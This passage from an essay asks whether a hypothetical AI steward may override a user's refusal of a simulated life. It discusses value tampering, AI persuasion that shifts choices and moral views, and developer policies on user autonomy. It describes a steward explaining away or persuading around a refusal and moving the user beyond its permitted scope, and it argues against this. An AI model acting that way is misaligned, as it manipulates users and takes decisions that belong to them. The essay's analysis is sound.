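Anyone judging the steward's case needs to know how many arguments it tried and whether it tested the preferences that support its plan as hard as those that conflict with it.

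Dale and Saad describe something similar, which they call value tampering. An AI that responds to debunking arguments could seek out the ones that would change its own values in a direction it prefers, for instance toward values that are easier to satisfy. Even if it handled each argument acceptably, a well-chosen series could lead it far from its original values. Their argument is about an AI changing its own values, but it is a modest inference that a steward might do the same to Ana's preferences, since the steward needs only a reason to prefer one conclusion and the freedom to choose its arguments.

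Some evidence suggests that training can produce this kind of reasoning. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports that models trained toward goals that conflicted with their written principles came up with plausible-sounding justifications for breaking those principles.

A steward's incentive to debunk Ana's preferences depends on how it is scored. If it loses points for frustrating her stated preferences, it gains less by explaining them away, but it may then gain by changing what she says she wants. Builders could also use a separate system to judge the debunking arguments, with a score that does not depend on whether Ana moves. That would help only if the judge did not share the steward's errors, a difficulty that a parliament also faces.

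### Models that show the bias too

A steward that diagnoses status quo bias in Ana may show the bias itself. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, first tested the bias in people. A chatbot gave each of 1,100 participants one of three decisions from Samuelson and Zeckhauser's experiments (the road-safety budget, the investments or the college jobs). Some participants got a neutral version, and others got a version with one of two options as the status quo. Before deciding, some had a simple conversation with the chatbot, and others had a demanding one full of comparisons and details to remember.

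After the simple conversation, 51 percent chose a 60/40 split of the safety budget when it was the status quo, compared with 23 percent in the neutral version and 14 percent when an even split was the status quo. For one of the college jobs, the figures were 70, 55 and 53 percent. Pilli and Nallur report no significant effect for investments, but the percentages they print would show a large one if read literally. The labels may therefore be wrong. The demanding conversation made people work harder but did not significantly change the bias.

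They then gave four OpenAI models each participant's demographic details and conversation up to the decision, and asked them to answer as that participant. When the instructions did not mention bias, GPT-4.1 showed the bias in the same two decisions as people did, but it greatly exaggerated the effect for the college jobs. GPT-5 matched the human pattern much less well. When instructed to be biased, the models showed the bias in all three decisions, including investments.

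A model can give biased answers when imitating a biased person without being biased itself, but GPT-4.1 and its smaller version also gave biased answers when they were given only the decision, with no participant to imitate. A steward with the same tendency might favor Ana's present life just because her file labeled it "current". That would protect her refusal only by accident, because the same tendency would favor the simulation if the file listed it as her default.

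The results on individuals matter more for Ana. GPT-4.1 predicted participants' choices with a precision of up to about 68 percent, but precision fell only slightly when the researchers replaced participants' side of the conversation with random text. The model was therefore relying mostly on the decision itself and hardly at all on what the person had said. Pilli and Nallur conclude that it could predict "what humans tend to do" but not what a particular human was likely to do. They suggest that the short conversations contained too few clues. A steward with years of records on Ana would have far more, but it should still have to show that its diagnosis depends on facts about her, perhaps by checking whether the diagnosis changes when someone swaps her records for a stranger's.

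### Refusals withdrawn after persuasion

The steward could talk Ana out of her refusal instead of explaining it away. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes work by Carroll and colleagues showing that recommendation systems can gain an incentive to give people wants that are easier to satisfy, as Armstrong and Mindermann warned. A steward with a similar incentive might sincerely report that Ana had reconsidered.

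AI systems can change what people choose. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep. They picked a fifth of the books at random to promote. Of the people who used an ordinary search page that ranked these books higher, 22 percent chose one, compared with 61 percent of those who used a chatbot that tried to persuade them. Clear "Sponsored" labels and a warning reduced the chatbot's figure only to 56 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

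Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead, and between 30 and 39 percent kept the book. The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and let people decide again. In the groups that faced active persuasion, the share keeping their book fell by only about five percentage points. The chatbot had promoted random books, regardless of whom they suited, yet most people who had kept their book still kept it after the disclosure. Status quo bias may have contributed, since they already owned the book by then. Ana's approval after full disclosure would therefore be weak evidence that the steward had persuaded her for good reasons.

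Chatbots can also shift people's moral views. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with a chatbot that argued either from utilitarian principles or from moral rules. Each group moved toward its chatbot's principles, and much of the change remained two weeks later. A steward whose theory of wellbeing counted only happiness might similarly persuade Ana of that theory and then treat her agreement as independent support for it.

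Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, studied 53 people and moved some of them toward leniency on some acts and strictness on others. The chatbot argued for leniency when a person rated an act above the midpoint of a nine-point immorality scale, and for strictness when the rating was below it. Lenient arguments lowered average ratings from about 7.5 to 7.1, strict ones raised them from 3.2 to 4.4, and both changes lasted two weeks. Because the chatbot always pushed toward the middle, some of the change could be extreme ratings drifting back on their own, though the researchers report analyses that rule this out. They infer that participants did not notice the influence, since participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, but this evidence is only indirect.

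Persuasion can work by changing what people value as well as what they know. In an open-ended experiment in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), where persuaders could succeed either way, OpenAI's o3 model did better than humans at getting people to choose a given proposal. The steward helps Ana judge the offer by her own standards if it corrects her mistaken belief that the machine breaks down, but it changes those standards if it makes her care less about her sister.

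A steward may influence her even without trying to persuade her. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 200 adults gave advice on dilemmas, some after chatting with an AI and others after reading a fixed AI-written response. The chats were not designed to persuade, but they temporarily shifted people's priorities toward a personal focus. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that asking people what they want already affects what they want, since different wordings produce different answers. They want AI developers to govern how systems influence preferences over time. That requires deciding which influences are good, and they acknowledge in the paper's July 2026 version that this takes further value judgments.

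*Who's in Charge?* (2026) offers criteria for separating moral learning from distortion in conversations with AI. A change counts as learning if the person reflects on the new view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that it represents her values, or if the change follows naturally from correcting a factual mistake. These criteria are sensible, but a person might feel that her new view was her own even if a chatbot could also have moved her to the opposite view.

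The effect on the evidence is easy to calculate with invented numbers. Suppose that after a fair explanation, 60 percent of people accept the machine if it is better for them and 20 percent accept if it is worse. Starting from even odds, an acceptance raises the chance that the machine is better to 0.60 ÷ 0.80, or 75 percent. Now add persuasion that wins over half of the people who would still have refused, whatever is good for them. Acceptances rise to 80 percent and 60 percent, so:

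chance that the machine is better, given an acceptance = 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.60) ≈ 57 percent

A refusal is equally strong evidence that the machine is worse with or without persuasion. Without persuasion, 40 percent of people refuse if the machine is better and 80 percent refuse if it is worse. Persuasion halves both figures, so the chance that the machine is worse, given a refusal, stays at 67 percent. If persuasion works better on people who would benefit, an acceptance is stronger evidence than it would be under these figures, but the steward would need to show that persuasion has this effect.

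AI systems can also change their own positions under argument. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), models debated moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds. Afterward, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 55 percent of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 25 percent. In tasks where they had to act, both changed their choices about 40 percent of the time. Some of these changes may have been improvements, so the figures don't measure error. But a steward that changes its positions this often could begin the year committed to honoring refusals and abandon that commitment after a long argument about bias from Ana, another AI or its own reading.

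## What wellbeing-directed AI is designed to do when users disagree

A steward can abandon a commitment to honoring refusals only if its developers gave it one. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. Both documents cover what a model should do when a user wants something that seems bad for her. Neither mentions experience machines or status quo bias, so applying them to Ana's case takes some interpretation. Both companies also admit that their models don't always behave as described.

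### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026 and uses it to train its general-access Claude models. (The constitution does not fully fit some of Anthropic's specialized models, and a purpose-built steward might be one of them.) Anthropic wants Claude to balance considerations including a user's request, her deeper goals, her long-term flourishing and her right to make decisions about her own life. For example, if a user wants a software bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude can raise its concerns but should then try to fix the bug her way.

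Anthropic takes the same approach when people may harm themselves. If someone plans a legal but very dangerous activity, Claude can express concern but should respect that the decision is theirs. This supports informing Ana and then honoring her answer. Her case is easier because she only wants to carry on with a reasonably good life.

The honesty rules limit how the steward could inform Ana. Claude should volunteer information that a person would want and should not sound more confident than it is, so the steward would have to tell her that the evidence of bias is weak. Anthropic also forbids persuasion techniques that exploit people's biases. That would probably rule out a free trial of the machine that continued until she canceled, if the steward was counting on status quo bias to keep her there.

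In a few places, Anthropic does rely on what people would want under other conditions. For example, Claude may let someone depend on it if they would endorse this on reflection, as when they want working code and don't want to learn programming. This use of reflection is fairly harmless because it limits the habits Claude encourages and doesn't allow Claude to act against anyone's will.

The definition of deception is more troublesome. Anthropic describes deception as trying to create false beliefs that a person has not consented to and would not consent to if she understood what was happening. The steward could argue that moving Ana into a simulated life would not deceive her, because she would consent to its false beliefs if she understood her own bias. This argument fails if "understood" means only knowing what the machine does, since Ana already knows that and has refused. But if "understood"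 could include a year of reflection, the steward could rely on the hypothetical consent that Enoch says cannot replace a person's actual decision.

Ana would still have the right to decide about her own life. But Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to fixed rules, and lists this right among several things for Claude to weigh. Judgment handles unexpected cases better than rules do, but someone can also argue a model out of its judgment.

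### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI relies more on rules. Its *Model Spec* (2025) compares the assistant to a conscientious employee, who may politely object when a request goes against the user's interests but respects her final decision. The requirements are stricter for assistants that act in the world. The assistant and the user must share an understanding of which goals it may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it has to stop and ask. Even if going beyond this scope seems to be in the user's best interest, the assistant must tell her and get her approval first.

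This is the closest either company comes to addressing Ana's case. Permission to run her finances, home and medical care does not cover moving her into a tank. OpenAI also wants every scope to have a time limit, after which the assistant stops until someone confirms a new scope. Ana could not knowingly renew the steward's authority from inside the machine, because she would not know that the steward was running her life.

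OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the reasoning behind these rules. OpenAI aims to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue that goal independently. If it trained them to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be judging morality on a very broad scale. OpenAI also argues that intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade one value against another. On this view, getting better at predicting Ana's happiness would not give the steward authority over her.

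Rules like these offer some protection against bad debunking arguments. OpenAI tells its models not to let moral or logical arguments in a conversation change how they interpret higher-ranking rules. A steward could therefore be convinced that Ana's refusal was worthless as evidence and still have no permission to move her.

The protection is weaker if the company that built the steward wants her moved. OpenAI ranks developers' instructions above users', and either the original user or the developer can approve a wider scope. A developer might try to include permission to relocate customers in the steward's instructions. OpenAI's promise not to allow its models to be used to undermine human autonomy should prevent this, but the promise is broad and needs interpretation. Anthropic is more specific. Businesses that build on Claude may restrict what it does for users, but may not turn it against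 users' basic interests or have it deceive them in harmful ways.

OpenAI does let its models resist some requests for the user's own good. In one of its examples, a user who has not slept for two nights feels close to universal truths and asks for the cheapest flight to Iceland the next day. The recommended reply lists no flights and suggests rest and a conversation with a professional or a trusted loved one. This looks like soft paternalism, since the user may not be in a state to choose, and it is very mild because the assistant only withholds its help. By the same reasoning, the steward could decline to arrange a permanent simulation if Ana suddenly demanded one after two sleepless nights, but it could not justify moving her into one after she calmly refused.

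Another rule reflects a contested view of what makes a life good. Since October 2025, OpenAI has required its models to support people's connection to the wider world. The models may not engage in any relationship that undermines a person's capacity or desire for relationships with other people, and users cannot waive this rule. OpenAI wrote it with AI companions in mind, but a permanent simulated life without real people seems to conflict with it too. A steward that followed the rule might therefore never offer Ana a simulated life, and might refuse to help a committed hedonist who asked for the machine.

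OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later updates to the Model Spec, in December 2025 and August 2026. The updates mostly concern teenagers, false premises and how models describe their own limits. OpenAI lists no change to the rules above.

### Training for wellbeing

Both companies want models to consider a person's wellbeing while carrying out her requests. Some researchers want to train models to promote wellbeing directly, a goal that is more likely to conflict with what people say they want.

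Anderson and colleagues start from how developers usually train chatbots. People compare pairs of replies, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. This rewards replies that please people at the end of a single exchange. A reply that is upsetting at first but helpful a year later tends to lose the comparison, and nobody checks later whether it helped. In their wellbeing mode, developers would wait days, weeks or longer after a conversation to measure outcomes such as regret, partly with established psychological questionnaires. They would also assess whole series of conversations instead of individual replies.

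The user would choose whether the AI acts as a concierge that does what she asks, a collaborator that thinks through the problem with her, or a coach that challenges her. If Ana chose a coach, it could question her refusal, but it would have to give its reasons, ideally in terms of goals she had stated herself. It might remind her that she once said she wanted to take more risks. She could then overrule it. This is the option of informing her and asking again, with the advantage that she has agreed in advance to some pressure.

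Delayed outcomes are hard to train on, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge, because they are sparse and noisy and many other things affect them. A rule of thumb for comparing two groups shows how much data this could take:

people needed in each group ≈ 16 ÷ (size of the effect)²

The effect is measured in standard deviations, which describe how much people differ from one another. If a style of advice improved life satisfaction by 0.2 standard deviations, 400 people in each group would usually be enough to detect it. Detecting an improvement of 0.02, which seems more realistic for a few conversations, would take 40,000 people in each group. A large chatbot company has that many users, but the result would be an average, and advice that helps people slightly on average could still be wrong for Ana.

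Training on regret would also favor the machine, because its users forget the decision they might have regretted. The user's power to overrule the coach matters more when the coach's advice relies on a measure that can be wrong in this way.

Laukkonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, propose a broader target. They compare today's AI safety research to psychology when it studied mostly illness. They argue that preventing harm is necessary, but that a harmless system may still do little to help people live well. They draw on research that counts health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships as parts of flourishing, and they want models to reason about trade-offs between these goods. They suggest changes at every stage of training, including which texts a model learns from, and new evaluations, since most current ones test for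 failures.

With a target like this, Ana's happiness would be only part of what the steward tried to promote. The machine would score very well on life satisfaction and badly on close relationships, at least if those have to be with real people. To decide, the steward would need to weight each part of the target, and under this proposal Ana would help set the weights. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that a system with hidden values could push people toward a narrow set of goals and justify this as kindness.

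They also deny that an AI should satisfy every preference, appropriate or not. In their view, whether it may resist a preference depends on who set the goal. Under what they call consented guidance, a person authorizes a system to align her immediate actions with her own higher-order goals. Under technocratic imposition, someone else defines or enforces those goals for her. A man who wants to stop gambling could ask his assistant to block betting sites for a day whenever he tries to visit one. If he curses at it on Saturday night, the assistant resists what he wants at that moment by keeping the block in place, as he had asked.

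Ana has given no such authorization, so moving her would be technocratic imposition. If she had once told the steward to push her whenever fear held her back, that would justify a frank conversation about the machine. It would be a very poor basis for moving her permanently, because she probably never imagined that her instruction covered such a thing. She also could not withdraw it afterward, whereas the gambler can decide for himself again the next day.

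The companies and researchers therefore agree fairly closely about Ana. All of them would let the steward inform or challenge her, and none argues for overriding her considered refusal. Their agreement is not strong evidence that this position is morally right, because companies also have commercial and legal reasons to avoid systems that overrule customers, and several of the researchers work for those companies.

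### People who hand over their judgment

These safeguards work best for someone like Ana, who has a view and states it. Many people instead ask an AI what they should want. In *Who's in Charge?*, researchers from Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto studied 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot service. They used Clio, a tool that finds patterns in conversations while protecting users' privacy.

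The researchers looked for conversations that could lead people to believe false things, make value judgments that were not authentically their own, or act against their values. For value judgments, they rated how much a user delegated moral questions to the AI, for example by having it decide whether a partner was "toxic" and whether to leave. They call this disempowerment potential because a transcript rarely shows what a person's values are or what she did next.

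Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. Severe risks to people's value judgments were rarer. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which the researchers treat as making disempowerment more likely. All of the risks were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health, where a steward would do much of its work. Because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, even low rates can mean many conversations.

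Some users gave up a lot of control to the AI. Over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, one group asked it to write romantic messages word for word and tell them how many hours to wait before sending them. Others called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for basic daily decisions. A few users sent messages the AI had drafted, then regretted it and felt the words had not been theirs.

A rule about honoring refusals would not have helped these users, because they did not refuse anything. If Ana had spent years letting her steward choose her messages, meals and friends, she might accept the machine simply because the steward suggested it. Her acceptance would be poor evidence of what is good for her, and it might not reflect her values either. The researchers argue that an AI that replaces a person's value judgments with its own risks disempowering that person, however good its intentions. They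 do not object to all deference, since people can knowingly let someone else decide for them.

Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more positively than average. Anthropic-style training uses a model to predict which replies people will prefer. The one the researchers tested was trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it still sometimes favored the more disempowering reply. Training on approval could therefore make the problem worse. Moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users submitted as feedback. The researchers don't know why, and the mix of people who submit feedback may have changed.

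This puts developers in a position a little like the steward's. They have evidence that people approve of some replies that may be bad for them, and they have to decide how much that approval should count. If they train a model to flatter people less, they set aside a preference that many users have. This is far less drastic than moving Ana, because users can see the change, complain about it and switch to another company's chatbot. The researchers also allow that the high ratings may reflect a robust human desire to defer, in which case it is less clear that developers should discount them.

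### The replacement of GPT-4o

A real dispute of this kind began in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, made it the default model in ChatGPT, and removed GPT-4o, which many people had talked to for over a year. OpenAI presented the change as a simplification in which one system would automatically switch between kinds of response. Users protested, and some described the change as losing a friend. Within days, OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying subscribers. Anderson and colleagues contrast complaints like these, that the assistant had turned cold, with earlier ones that it was too flattering.

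The reprieve lasted about six months. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, giving its remaining users 15 days' notice. Users of two other models later got 30 and 90 days. OpenAI also retired GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o, from ChatGPT on February 13. Outside developers could still build on GPT-4o at that point. OpenAI had also made its newer GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January and offered settings for warmth and emoji.

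OpenAI first made the change without asking, then honored the objections for a while, and finally went ahead with more notice. But it was deciding what service to provide, whereas the steward would be deciding where Ana lives. A person's authority over her own life does not obviously include a right to have a company run a particular model indefinitely. The protest shows that some people strongly preferred GPT-4o, and ignoring that preference hurts them. The protest is weaker evidence that GPT-4o was better for them, especially because a model can increase people's attachment by flattering them.

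The new settings could satisfy someone who missed only GPT-4o's tone, but not someone who wanted that particular companion back, just as enhanced copies of Ana's friends would not satisfy her. If Cohen is right that people can have reason to keep a particular valued thing, wanting that companion back was not necessarily a mistake. The user could still be wrong about what GPT-4o was, for instance if she thought it remembered and missed her.

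It is unclear from the protest whether people objected to losing GPT-4o because of status quo bias or because they preferred its qualities. Some went back to GPT-4o when GPT-5 was the default, which simple inertia would not explain, but they had used GPT-5 for only a few days, so their attachment to GPT-4o could easily have survived the switch. To separate the two explanations, researchers would also need to observe people who had spent months with GPT-5 and then lost it to GPT-4o, and nobody ran that comparison.

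Suppose a company gave new users one of the two models at random and switched everyone to the other after six months. To take invented numbers, 40 percent of those who lost GPT-4o ask for it back, and 25 percent of those who lost GPT-5 do. Suppose also that everyone who objects either prefers the qualities of the model she lost or would object to losing whichever model she had. The second kind of person would object in both groups, so:

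largest share who object only from attachment = 25 percent

smallest share who object because they prefer GPT-4o = 40 − 25 = 15 percent

The share attached to whichever model they had could also be zero, if 40 percent of people simply like GPT-4o better and 25 percent like GPT-5 better. Letting other new users try both models equally before choosing would help narrow the range. The events of August 2025 don't provide even a rough version of the first of these figures, because the protesters were not a random sample of users. The protest could therefore have come entirely from attachment or entirely from a preference for GPT-4o's qualities.
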